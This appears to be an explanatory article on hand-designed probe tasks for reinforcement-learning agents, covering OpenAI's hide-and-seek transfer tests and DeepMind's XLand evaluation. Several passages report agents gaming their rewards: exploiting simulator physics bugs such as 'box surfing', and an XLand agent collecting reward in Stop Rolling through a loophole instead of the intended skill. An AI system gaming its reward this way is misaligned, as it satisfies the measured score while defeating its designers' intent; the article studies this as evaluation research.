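# Hand-authored test tasks for reinforcement-learning agents trained in procedurally generated worlds

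## Why people write test tasks by hand when a program can generate them

Hand-authored probe tasks are test levels that people design for agents, usually inside a video game or a simulated physical world. A computer program generates the agents' practice tasks, often millions of them. The agents' developers keep the handmade levels out of training and use each one to test for a particular skill, such as building a ramp. The program could also generate any number of tests with almost no extra work, but people write them by hand because of how these agents learn and what a generator leaves out.

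### Reinforcement learning and memorised levels

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action. The environment changes in response and may return a reward, a number that the designers attach to the outcomes they want. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an attempt, which most papers call an episode. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes a typical set-up from XLand, a 3D world of games that the laboratory DeepMind built. The agent receives a first-person picture and a goal, such as being near a purple sphere. It earns a reward of 1 for every time step at which the goal holds, and an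 episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play.

Researchers long tested agents on the same levels they had trained them on. This was standard practice on the Atari games that the field used as a benchmark, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) criticises it. An agent can do well on a fixed level by memorising a sequence of moves. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) reports an example from a simple 2D version of the game Zelda. An agent trained on one level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 points on it, but did worse than a player choosing actions at random on three of the other four levels that came with the game.

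A longer list of levels does not help much if the list is fixed. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 16 games in which the levels always came in the same order. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the order was shuffled, they showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

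The usual remedy is a procedural generator, a program that produces training tasks within rules its designers set. The Zelda generator that Justesen and colleagues wrote draws a maze, removes some walls at random and places the player on an empty tile. It then places a key and an exit door far from the player and scatters enemies around the maze. Across the four games in that study, the generators could produce roughly 10^8 different levels per game at low difficulty and 10^24 at high difficulty. No agent can memorise that many, so it has to learn something that carries over between levels.

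How much variety that takes is an empirical matter. Researchers often measure it with the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels)

Here π is the policy and R is the average total reward it collects. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The gap needs to be read together with the test score because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

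### Four kinds of test

The easiest way to test such an agent is on new levels from the generator, with only those levels excluded from training. There can be thousands of them, nobody's preferences affect which ones are chosen, and the agent's average score estimates how well it will do on the next level from the same generator. But Kirk and colleagues argue that if training already draws on the generator's whole range, holding out some levels tests for little beyond memorisation. They still want this test to become the standard in the field, because the earlier practice was to hold out no levels.

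Sampled tests also make it hard to tell why an agent fails. In many generators, a single random number, the seed, fixes everything about a level, so a researcher cannot ask for the same level with more enemies or a longer route. Some generators do expose their settings, which allows finer tests. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains with friction anywhere between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity anywhere in that range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values the agent has only seen separately, and a test with friction at 0.2 uses a value outside the training range. Even with such generators, researchers can vary only the settings that the designers made adjustable.

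Handmade levels avoid that limit, and agents sometimes score very differently on them. In Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, Justesen and colleagues' best agents won 81% of new generated levels at medium difficulty and 57% at the highest, but none of the five levels that people had designed. In Solarfox, a game of collecting gems, one agent in the same study scored about as well on the human-designed levels as on the generated ones, though that result rests on a single training run. A score on handmade levels therefore depends partly on the agent and partly on how closely the generated levels resemble what a person would design.

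The Frogs levels were ordinary game levels that nobody had built to isolate a skill, so they showed that the agents failed but not what they had failed at. A probe task's author arranges the level so that success should require one identifiable ability. However, a few dozen probes are not a random sample, so their average score does not estimate performance on some wider population of tasks. The author's choice of which skills to test also adds biases.

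A test task can also be new only because it includes an unfamiliar player. In XLand each player sees its own goal but not the others' goals, so an agent that has practised with only a few partners may come to rely on their habits. Putting an unfamiliar player into a familiar world tests for that. Kirk and colleagues leave such tests out of their survey. They note that another player can be treated mathematically as part of the environment, but that researchers tend to use quite different methods for this problem. The results are also harder to interpret. A low score may mean that the agent is inflexible or that the new player is good, and some goals depend on the new player's help. Stooke and colleagues found XLand tasks that rewarded the agent only when its opponent held a certain object, which neither the agent nor a human player could force.

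Finally, the experimenter can change the task partway through an attempt. During training, XLand agents had one goal from start to finish. Stooke and colleagues took 500 simple tasks, extended each attempt to one and a half times the normal length, and swapped the goal after the first third. For comparison, they ran the same agent on the same games but wiped its memory at the swap. The two scores were almost identical, so the old goal did not noticeably interfere with the new one. The comparison isolates the effect of the interruption, but the test was narrow, since every goal consisted of a single condition and the other players stood still.

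These tests can overlap. The 500 interrupted tasks came from a sampled test set, and a handmade level may well include an unfamiliar co-player.

### The missing path

In a hypothetical example, a team trains robots to walk to a flag in a room. Its generator places walls at random and discards every room that has no walkable path from the robot to the flag. Each room also contains a crate that the robot can stand on to climb over a wall. Because of the filter, the generator never produces a room where the robot must use the crate to reach the flag.

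Suppose two robots are trained in generated rooms where the way to the flag is never blocked. Both walk to the flag by the same route, so their scores are equal. If a wall blocked the way, robot A would bump against it until time ran out, while robot B would push the crate to the wall and climb over. No number of new rooms from the generator will reveal this difference, but a person can reveal it in a few minutes by drawing one room with a wall straight across the middle.

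Making the blocked room very rare instead of impossible barely helps. If the filter lets through one blocked room in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 rooms contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%. If exactly one turns up and the robot fails it, the robot's success rate drops by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little for anyone to notice.

The team's filter was sensible because a robot learns nothing from a room in which no action can earn a reward. Kirk and colleagues observe that placing blocks at random on a grid will produce some unsolvable mazes, and that researchers normally assume their generated levels can be solved. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of the levels in each of their games were solvable. But checking for a walkable path is a crude test of solvability, because it removes rooms that a robot could solve by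 climbing along with those it could not solve at all. Of the removed rooms, only the ones solvable by climbing separate A from B.

XLand's generator lays floor tiles under rules that keep the playable area connected. Stooke and colleagues built a level by hand in which the target stood on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. They say this situation could not occur in training.

The result from a single handmade room can be ambiguous. If a robot fails to reach a flag behind a wall, it may never have learned to climb, or it may just be unable to see the flag. Testing it in a second room, identical except for a gap that lets it through the wall but keeps the flag hidden, would help to show which. The robot also needs several attempts, because a single success could be luck, such as a crate happening to end up in the right place.

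### The reasons designers give

XLand already had thousands of sampled test tasks, but Stooke and colleagues give two reasons for also writing 42 by hand. The first is that people can interpret the results, whereas with automatically generated tasks "it can be hard to know what challenges an individual task poses". The second is that many of the handmade tasks lie outside what the generator produces, or pose challenges that it produces extremely rarely.

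The room with the missing path satisfies both conditions, but a task can easily meet only one. Hide and seek is very readable, and Stooke and colleagues list it among the tasks far outside their agent's training. But they also mention that the agent trained on games in which its goal was to see the other player, who had a different goal. Success at seeking is therefore weaker evidence of generality than success in a world without ramps, even though both tasks were handmade and held out. Readability also has limits, because an agent may find a way to the reward that the designer never thought of.

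A researcher can also get the advantages of a probe without being limited to a single level. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that mix random generation with direct control. They cite MiniHack, where a researcher can specify part of a level in a description language and let the program fill in the rest. In the robot example, a person would still have to think of blocking the path and fix the wall across the middle, but the program could randomize everything else. Testing the robot in a thousand different blocked rooms would then give a proper success rate.

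### Testing with and without further training

All the tests so far are zero-shot, meaning the agent attempts the new task with no further training on it. Kirk and colleagues define the term strictly, ruling out any training on the test tasks and any data from them. The agent may still adapt during the attempt by remembering what it has just tried, as long as its network's weights stay fixed.

The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the agent further on the test task before measuring its performance. Stooke and colleagues did this for 100 million extra steps, or about 30 minutes, on a selection of the handmade XLand levels. They also trained a fresh network from scratch for the same number of steps. To compare the results, they divided each score by 900, the reward for satisfying the goal at every step.

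| Agent | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the test level | 9% |
| General agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| General agent after fine-tuning | 77% |

No policy can reach 900, because it needs time to walk to things, so each agent's share of the achievable reward is somewhat higher. The paper also reports that fine-tuning improved the reward by 340% on average. That is hard to reconcile with a rise from 39% to 77%, unless it is an average of ratios, which a few levels with very low starting scores would inflate. The paper also has the striking result that agents starting from scratch fail on most of the tasks. DeepMind's public summary, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), goes further and says that these agents "cannot learn these tasks at all".

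Zero-shot and fine-tuned scores measure different things. On one level, the agent had to lure another player onto a particular floor. It failed zero-shot but succeeded consistently after half an hour of practice. This is good evidence that its earlier training gave it a useful starting point for learning the task, but no evidence that it could lead another player around beforehand. Once the agent has practised on a level, that level is also no longer held out.

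### Probes of behaviour and probes of a network

In machine learning, "probe" can also mean a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce, to find out whether they carry some piece of information. In a related analysis, Stooke and colleagues grouped their XLand agent's activations into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched facts about the game. They counted a fact as present if they could recover it with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. The clusters met this threshold for whether the agent was currently in a rewarding state, although the reward was not among the agent's inputs.

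A probe task tests what the agent does, while a classifier on its activations tests what information its network holds. Robot A's activations might encode that the path is blocked even though the robot keeps bumping into the wall.

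## OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents and their five transfer tests (2019)

OpenAI trained agents to play hide and seek in a simulated physical world. The agents learned to build forts and climb ramps, although they weren't directly rewarded for either. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used five tests to find out whether such skills carried over to other tasks, and the results were mixed. The tests include both kinds of probe. Four score what an agent does, and the fifth reads an answer from its network's activations.

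### The game and its six strategies

For each game, a program lays out rooms and walls at random and scatters boxes and ramps that the agents can push and lock in place. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, each team has one to three agents and a game lasts 240 moves. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, according to OpenAI's post about the project, the hiders get a reward of +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward.

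The agents learned by playing against each other, so each strategy that worked for one team became a problem for the other. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders were walling themselves in with boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were pushing ramps up to the walls and jumping in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.

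After almost 390 million games, when the researchers suspected that the agents had nothing more to learn, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the arena to look for hiders. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets an agent move a box while standing on it. By 458 million games, the hiders were locking the boxes as well.

Some of these strategies therefore depend on quirks of the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about such surprises, recounts that the first versions of the arena had no outer boundary, and that the agents kept finding bugs in the physics after the researchers fixed this. The agents' progress also depended on the amount of data used for each update of the network. When OpenAI used smaller batches, the agents never reached the ramp-locking stage in the games allotted to them.

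### Why reward curves and videos were not enough

In most reinforcement learning, a rising reward means the agent is improving. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so if both teams improve at the same rate, the average reward can stay flat, just as it would if both had stopped learning.

A rating such as Elo, the chess rating, solves part of this problem. It scores a policy by its results against other policies, including older versions of itself, so it can show that today's seekers beat last week's. But it cannot show whether they have learned to use ramps or only got better at chasing. OpenAI also considered statistics about the objects, such as how far the agents move the boxes. These can be ambiguous, since total distance does not reveal direction. Researchers also have to choose each statistic in advance, so they would not have chosen one for box surfing, which nobody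 had expected.

The researchers could see the new strategies by watching the agents play, but Baker and colleagues expected that judging progress this way "will become intractable" as environments grow. Even with more viewers, watching would not show whether the agents built a fort through a general ability to enclose things or through a routine that works only in this game. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour looked humanlike but that it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way.

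### What the agent has to do in each test

The five tests use the same actions, observations and types of object as hide and seek. The researchers kept the tests' goals and particular arrangements of objects out of training. A person devised each test, but many details vary at random between attempts, so an agent cannot pass by memorising a single level.

Object Counting tests for object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The agent is held in place and watches six boxes move left or right until a wall hides them. It has no action for reporting how many went each way, so the researchers froze its network and trained a classifier to predict the counts from its memory state. The test therefore measures only whether the network retains the information.

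In Lock and Return, the agent has to find a single box among six randomly arranged rooms, lock it and go back to where it started. The task is meant to test whether the agent can remember a place while doing something else.

Sequential Lock has four boxes spread over three rooms without doors, each containing a ramp. The agent has to lock the boxes in a certain order, which it cannot see, and a box will not lock out of turn. It must find the order by trial, remember which boxes it has already dealt with and climb from room to room. The test is the hardest of the five to interpret because a low score could come from poor memory, search or climbing.

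The other two tests concern moving objects. In Construction from Blueprint, the agent has eight boxes and must place one precisely on each of up to four marked sites. In Shelter Construction, it has three long boxes and five cubic ones, and must build a shelter around an immovable cylinder. This test most resembles what hiders do in the game.

### How the comparison worked

Except in Object Counting, the agents trained further on each test before the researchers judged them. Baker and colleagues compared three starting points:

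- a network that had learned hide and seek
- a network with random weights, which had to learn the test from scratch
- a network that had trained in the same kind of world with an exploration bonus instead of an opponent

The exploration bonus rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. In a common form, the bonus is proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. OpenAI first defined a state by the positions of the boxes alone, which rewards the agent for moving boxes to new places. When the state included everything the agent could observe, the agent interacted with the objects in fewer meaningful ways.

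Comparing the hide-and-seek agents with the random network shows whether their earlier training helped. An advantage over the exploring agent suggests that they learned something from competition that it did not learn from moving boxes around for novelty.

One practical reason the researchers did not test the hide-and-seek agents without further training is that the agents have no input that specifies the goal. An agent placed next to a cylinder and some boxes can learn that it should build a shelter only through rewards during training. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), by contrast, the robot policy receives a goal arrangement of the objects as input, so the researchers could test it zero-shot on handmade tasks such as flipping and stacking blocks by giving it new goal arrangements.

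Baker and colleagues also reset the final layer of each network to random values at the start of fine-tuning, which made skills the agent already had harder to detect. On every test, the agent had to relearn the last step in turning its internal features into actions, even if the rest of its network already held much of what the task required.

### Results

| Test | Intended skill | Result for agents pretrained on hide and seek |
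|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Keeping track of hidden objects | Slightly worse than agents pretrained by exploration |
| Lock and Return | Remembering a place | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Sequential Lock | Memory, search and ramp use | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Construction from Blueprint | Placing objects precisely | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
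| Shelter Construction | Building an enclosure | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The agents pretrained on hide and seek won three of the five tests, but by small margins, and the comparisons rest on three training runs per method, or six for Construction from Blueprint. OpenAI writes that the pretraining did not drastically improve the scores or the speed of learning.

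The result for Shelter Construction is the strangest. Agents that had built forts over hundreds of millions of games learned to build a shelter no faster than a network trained from scratch. OpenAI attributes this to the agents' skills being "entangled". On this view, what the network knows about building is mixed up with everything else it knows about hide and seek, and a small amount of fine-tuning cannot separate the two. The network therefore has no separate routine for enclosing something that it could apply to a cylinder.

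Baker and colleagues suspect that pretraining helped where agents could reuse features, meaning ways of representing boxes, walls and positions, and that the other tests required reusing whole skills, which is harder. This is plausible but hard to check against the five results. Placing boxes on marked sites seems as much a building skill as enclosing a cylinder, yet pretraining helped with only one of them. The researchers did not run an experiment to separate the reuse of features from the reuse of skills.

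OpenAI's researchers ran the tests on agents from each of the six stages of training. Performance on the two navigation tests, Lock and Return and Sequential Lock, improved from stage to stage, which suggests that the agents' memory was getting better. Performance on the two construction tests had no clear relation to the stage, even though the agents had progressed in hide-and-seek from running away to building forts to defending them against ramps. Performance on Object Counting changed during training but showed no lasting improvement.

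### What faster learning shows

If an agent learns a test faster than a fresh network, and the difference holds up over enough training runs, that is fair evidence that the agent reused something it learned earlier. But it does not show what the agent reused. In Lock and Return, the agent might learn faster because it remembers places better, or only because it already knows how to walk through a doorway. The comparison with the exploring agent helps, because that agent also had practice moving around, but competition may have given the hide-and-seek agents more practice at ordinary navigation.

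The comparison matters more than the score, because an agent can master these tests without any general ability. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) turned Lock and Return into a training task for several agents, who had to lock all the boxes and return to their starting places. Its method, which used a curriculum that began with easy cases, reached a success rate of about 97%, while the competing methods stayed at around 5% or less. Because the agents were scored on the same task they had practised, their success shows that the curriculum worked but doesn't measure transfer from another game.

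Prior knowledge can also make behaviour in the game itself harder to interpret. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisits hide and seek with agents built on foundation models, large networks that have already learned about objects, tools and geometry from the web. The paper credits this knowledge, along with written playbooks that the agents revise, for how quickly they learn to use tools effectively. A seeker that climbs a ramp in this version may have had the idea before it started playing, whereas OpenAI's seekers had to discover it through play. Comparing such an agent with a network trained from scratch would measure both the value of the foundation model and anything the agent had learned from the game.

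### Why a weak result does not show that a skill is missing

Despite the Shelter Construction result, OpenAI says its agents have the "latent skill" to build shelters, because anyone can watch them do it in the game. The researchers had designed the test because they expected observation to stop being enough, yet they relied on observation to interpret it. They were right to in this case, but in a larger world where nobody had seen the agents build forts, the same result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that they had never learned to build.

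Later work shows how fine-tuning can hide a skill that an agent is known to have. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, gave a simulated robot a sequence of four jobs: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, removing a bolt from a wall and pushing an object around a wall. Their pretrained robot could already do the last two, but with ordinary fine-tuning it did about as badly as one that started from scratch. While it was learning to hammer, it hardly ever reached the later jobs, and the changes to its network destroyed its ability to do them.

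The researchers then penalised the robot for departing from its pretrained behaviour in situations it had already mastered. With that penalty, it completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts. The original skills had been present throughout, but the standard comparison with training from scratch had not detected them.

Something similar may have happened to OpenAI's agents, but nobody has shown that it did. With a reset final layer, an agent would start Shelter Construction by moving more or less aimlessly, and could lose useful knowledge before it got close to finishing a shelter. The skill may also have been intact but too narrow for the test. A hider shuts itself in because seekers are coming, whereas the test has no seekers and the agent has to protect a cylinder. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised the broader form of this question with Quanta Magazine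 when he asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to make them able to solve problems they have never met.

Different experiments could separate these explanations. Fine-tuning with a penalty against forgetting would help to show whether the agents had lost a skill that they could otherwise have used. The researchers could have tested how narrow the skill was by keeping the game and changing the map, for example by putting a hider in an open arena with only long boxes and no walls to build against. The hider would keep its usual goal and its original final layer, so it would need no further training.

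## XLand's 42 hand-authored tasks: design, scores and failures (2021)

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had no input specifying a goal, so almost every new test began with more training. The XLand agents received their goal as an input at every time step, so Stooke and colleagues could test them in unfamiliar games without further training. The researchers used thousands of generated tasks and 42 designed by people. The final agent earned some reward on 36 of the 42 and none on the other six. Most of those failures involved situations that were absent from its training or rarely rewarded there.

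### How a task is built

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a walled floor of tiles at up to six heights, with ramps between some of the levels. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, and fixes the starting positions of up to three players. A player can pick up an object with a beam and carry it. Each player has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget makes an object or another player vanish for three seconds and then reappear where it started.

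The game gives each player a goal. The generator builds goals from simple statements that are either true or false at any moment, using the relations "near", "on", "see" and "hold". "Near" means within a metre, in a world where the players are 1.65 metres tall. Stooke and colleagues list 212 of these statements, such as hold(me, purple cube) and on(purple cube, white floor). The generator joins statements or their negations with AND to make an option, and can then join several options with OR. In XRPS, a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, every player has this goal:

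```
    hold(me, yellow sphere)
      AND NOT hold(opponent, yellow sphere)
      AND NOT hold(opponent, purple sphere)
OR  hold(me, purple sphere)
      AND NOT hold(opponent, purple sphere)
      AND NOT hold(opponent, black sphere)
OR  hold(me, black sphere)
      AND NOT hold(opponent, black sphere)
      AND NOT hold(opponent, yellow sphere)
```

Purple therefore beats yellow, black beats purple, and yellow beats black. The reward at each time step follows directly from the goal:

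r(s) = max over options i of ( min over statements j in option i of φ_ij(s) )

Here s is the current state of the world, and φ_ij(s) is 1 if statement j of option i is true and 0 if false. The minimum works as AND, since a single false statement makes the option 0, and the maximum works as OR.

The same game can require quite different behaviour depending on the world and the co-players. Holding a sphere is trivial if the sphere is in front of the agent, but the agent must search for it if it is behind a hill, and compete for it if the other player is also trying to hold it.

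### How the agents trained

XLand allows more than 10^37 different two-player games with goals of at most three options and three statements per option. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million unique tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds.

A program chose these tasks to suit the agent's current ability. It ran the agent ten times on each task that the generator proposed and compared the results with those of a player acting at random. It rejected the task if the agent already did well, if the random player did well, or if the agent too rarely beat the random player. The thresholds changed during training, but the program would always have rejected a task on which the agent scored nothing in all ten attempts. When Stooke and colleagues removed this filtering in a separate experiment, performance on the agent's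 weaker games fell by about 65%.

Training ran through five generations of agents. The first two generations earned rewards for making their goal true, then false, then true again, which encouraged them to interact with the world. From the third generation on, the agents earned the ordinary reward. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also served as a co-player during training.

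### How the researchers held out each test set

The sampled test set has 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The researchers combined each pair with seven different co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. One co-player stands still, another acts at random, and the other five are agents from earlier in the project, trained on simpler versions of the tasks.

People's judgement shaped the sampled set too, although nobody designed its tasks individually. Random sampling almost never produces a fully competitive game, so Stooke and colleagues searched for games with particular levels of competition and balance and took equal numbers from each band. They also added worlds with a central island or door-like bottlenecks, which they had rarely seen the generator produce.

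The training program rejected any world that matched a test world and any game that matched a test game, even if the games matched only after swapping the objects' colours. The agent therefore had not seen the test worlds or games in training, but the test games could still closely resemble games it had trained on. Under the rule in the appendix, a training game could differ from a test game in a single statement.

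The researchers say they also held out the 42 hand-authored tasks from all training and from the sampled sets. They do not explain whether they excluded only the complete tasks or also the same games in different worlds. They say separately that the game of hide and seek was not part of the training space. But DeepMind gives a symmetric hide and seek as an example of the games that the agents train on. Each player's goal in it is to see the opponent without being seen, which is the handmade seeker's goal and the handmade hider's goal joined by AND. An agent that had practised it would have practised both roles at once, so its success on the two handmade versions would be weak evidence of a new skill.

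Other handmade tasks differ much more from the training tasks. Their designers could build a world out of one long slope, add a chasm, leave out the ramps or script the co-player. In a task called Solve AGI, the agent has to put a black sphere on a red floor while the other player tries to take whatever the agent is holding.

### Four tasks, and what changed between generations

Stooke and colleagues compared how the best agents of the fourth and fifth generations behaved on several handmade tasks. Their descriptions show differences that a score would not show, but rely on words like "often" and "usually", without counts.

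Capture the Cube is a version of capture the flag. Each player has a base with a cube, and the agent earns a reward while both cubes touch its own base's floor. The generation 4 and generation 5 agents could both reach the opponent's base and grab the cube. The generation 4 agent often failed to find its way back, and the opponent often tagged it, which sent it to its starting point. The generation 5 agent usually made it back. The agent seems to have improved mainly at navigation, which it could have practised in almost any training game.

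In Stop Rolling, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope. The agent earns a reward as long as the sphere is not touching the bottom floor and the agent is not holding it. The generation 4 agent exploited a loophole by lifting the sphere, letting go, and collecting a reward during the sphere's brief fall. The generation 5 agent's behavior looks much more like the skill in the task's name. It threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, often trapping it between its body and a wall and then collecting rewards for the rest of the game without moving.

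XRPS Counter Yellow Sphere uses the goal above, with an opponent that always tries to hold the yellow sphere. The obvious answer is to hold the purple sphere, which beats yellow. The generation 4 agent tended to pick up a sphere at random, and when it picked black, it earned nothing. The generation 5 agent stole the yellow sphere from the opponent and kept it away, which earns a reward because the opponent is then holding nothing. But neither agent sought out the purple sphere, so neither showed that it could choose a counter to what the opponent was doing.

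The opponent always goes for the black sphere in one sister task and the purple sphere in the other. The same trick works in both, because a player can score by holding that sphere while the opponent is empty-handed. An agent could therefore pass all three tasks by taking whichever sphere the opponent goes for. If the opponent held its sphere out of reach, the agent would have to choose a colour that wins instead.

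In Make Follow, the other player's policy is to follow the agent, and the agent earns a reward when that player touches a certain floor. The final agent never scored on this task, and there is no comparison between generations for it.

The changes in King of the Hill and hide and seek were similar to those in Capture the Cube. Both agents could defend the top of the hill, but the older one sometimes got stuck in a loop on the way up. When playing as the seeker, the older agent stood still once it had found the other player, who could then walk out of view, whereas the newer agent kept following.

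### Which tasks the agent passed

The appendix lists all 42 tasks, with a tick where the agent's return (its total reward in a game) was above zero. There are 36 ticks and six crosses. The table below groups the tasks by what the agent has to do.

| Type of task | Tasks | Ticks | Crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or staying at a place or object | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Taking and holding high ground | 6 | 6 | 0 |
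| Moving or holding an object, with or against others | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Choosing between several rewarding options | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hiding, seeking and tagging | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stopping a rolling sphere | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Using objects to climb or to cross a gap | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Guiding another player | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Five of the six failures fall into the last two groups. The agent did well when it could succeed by moving itself, moving an object or getting rid of an opponent, but badly when it had to build a route or bring another player somewhere.

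The remaining failure, Find Cube With Teaser, is harder to explain. The agent can see the cube it needs but cannot walk straight to it. It passed Find Cube, which doesn't have this restriction, and Navigation With Teaser, where the target is a floor instead of a cube, so the indirect route alone probably didn't cause the failure. A floor may be an easier target because touching any part of it counts, but Stooke and colleagues don't discuss this case.

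A tick is very easy to earn, because one rewarding time step out of 900 is enough. In Stay Where You Spawn, the agent only has to remain where it starts. In the three Stop Rolling tasks, the sphere begins at the top of the slope with nobody holding it, so by the rules of the task the agent earns its first rewards before doing anything. An agent that never moved would therefore get at least four of the 36 ticks. The hider in hide and seek only has to be out of sight for one time step. The tables don't include results for an agent acting at random, which would have shown how many of the other ticks require any skill. They also don't give the number of attempts for each result, so a cross could mean a few failures or hundreds.

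### What the average return adds

The final agent averaged a return of 585 out of a possible 900 on the handmade tasks. Stooke and colleagues describe this as provably at least 65% of what an optimal policy would earn, which follows because no policy can earn more than 900.

If the six failed tasks contributed nothing, the other 36 must have averaged about 683:

585 × 42 / 36 = 682.5

So the agent must have spent much of its time in rewarding states on many of the tasks it passed, which the ticks alone don't show. But the average combines tasks with very different achievable scores. An agent can earn nearly full marks on Stay Where You Spawn by standing still. In Capture the Cube, only one player can be in a rewarding state at a time, so an excellent agent would average at most 450 against an equally good opponent.

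The researchers make this objection themselves when they explain how they score the sampled tasks, arguing that a plain average gives too much weight to tasks with a high maximum and can hide complete failures. They instead divided the agent's score on each sampled game by an estimate of the best achievable score, based on other trained agents, and reported the distribution of the results. The median was 112%, so the agent beat the estimate on a typical game, and the 10th percentile was 82%. The handmade tasks have no equivalent figures.

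### Gaps and ramps

In the gap tasks, an object is on the far side of a chasm. The agent is supposed to build a ramp across, but it falls in and cannot get out.

The cause is probably the generator's rules, which keep the playable area connected. Stooke and colleagues note that training worlds contained no inescapable regions. Agents could fall in many places, but they could always walk back up. One part of the generation process favoured worlds in which an agent sometimes succeeded and often failed, and it produced paths so thin that the agent easily fell off.

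Falling therefore delayed the agents but never lost them the game. Stepping off a ledge may even have been a sensible way to reach a lower floor quickly. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. A simpler explanation is that the agents never had a reason to avoid drops during training, so they treat a chasm like any other ledge.

The gap tasks are therefore also weak evidence of whether the agent can build a bridge, because once it is at the bottom of the chasm, it has no chance to try using the objects. A better test would add a ramp leading out of the chasm and back to the start. If the agent climbed out and still never tried to bridge the gap, its failure could be attributed to a problem with building.

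The reports on these tasks are not quite consistent. The researchers describe the gap tasks in general as failures, but their table has a tick for Tool Use Gap 1 and a cross for Tool Use Gap 2, which is the same task with a wider gap. Perhaps the agent crossed the narrower gap once or twice by luck. The table also has a cross for Tool Use Climb 1, where the agent has to use objects to reach a higher floor, although a filmed episode seems to show the agent doing this.

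The agent also failed on tasks that need several ramps to climb several floors. The list of 42 contains only one climbing task, so either that task needs more than one ramp or the researchers tried some tasks that they did not list. A task that needs several ramps is much better at separating skill from luck than a task that needs one. Suppose an agent throws objects around and ends up with a usable ramp in one attempt out of ten. If each ramp has the same chance, the agent will get three in a row in about one attempt out of a thousand. An agent that knew how to build a ramp would find the second and third only slightly harder than the first.

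### Leading another player

Make Follow looks like the easiest of the failed tasks. The other player wants to stay near the agent, so the agent could walk onto the target floor and wait for it to follow. The agent never succeeded on either the easy version or the hard one, where the floor is higher and smaller. It also failed Sheep Herder, where it had to get the other player to stand near certain objects.

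Stooke and colleagues attribute the failure to a missing theory of mind, meaning the ability to work out what another player wants. They argue that because the agent cannot see the other player's goal, it could only succeed by experimenting with how that player reacts, which it does not do. The task may not require this ability, however, since an agent that habitually walked to any floor named in its goal would pass without understanding the other player. The failure shows that the agent lacks even this crude habit, at least for goals about another player's position.

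The sampled test set contains goals of the same kind, and the researchers treated them very differently. They looked for sampled tasks on which none of their agents had ever scored, and found that a few percent of the set fell into this group. When they investigated, they found four causes:

- The agent had to put the opponent on a particular floor.
- The agent had to make the co-player hold an object.
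- In one task, a combination of two statements amounted to putting the co-player on a given floor.
- In one task, a rare physics bug had placed the object outside the reachable area.

They concluded that even a human could not solve these tasks and set them aside. That is plainly right for the physics bug and for making a motionless player pick something up, but less obvious for putting another player on a floor. Agents in King of the Hill can push an opponent away from the top, so a person might sometimes be able to push a player onto a nearby floor. The researchers say more cautiously in the text that such goals "can also be impossible" given the physics of the game. They also started their search for impossible tasks from the agents' failures, so they would have missed impossible-looking goals that an agent had achieved by luck.

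In Make Follow, the agent has to get the other player onto a particular floor, which is also the goal in the first group of excluded tasks. Only the co-player differs. The goal may be impossible if that player never moves, but it takes only a short walk if the player follows the agent. Whether a goal is possible therefore depends on the co-player, and the sampled set had only seven. The generator also could not have produced the follower's goal, because none of the 212 statements describes one player being near another. The closest available goal is to see the agent, and a player with that goal may well follow it around.

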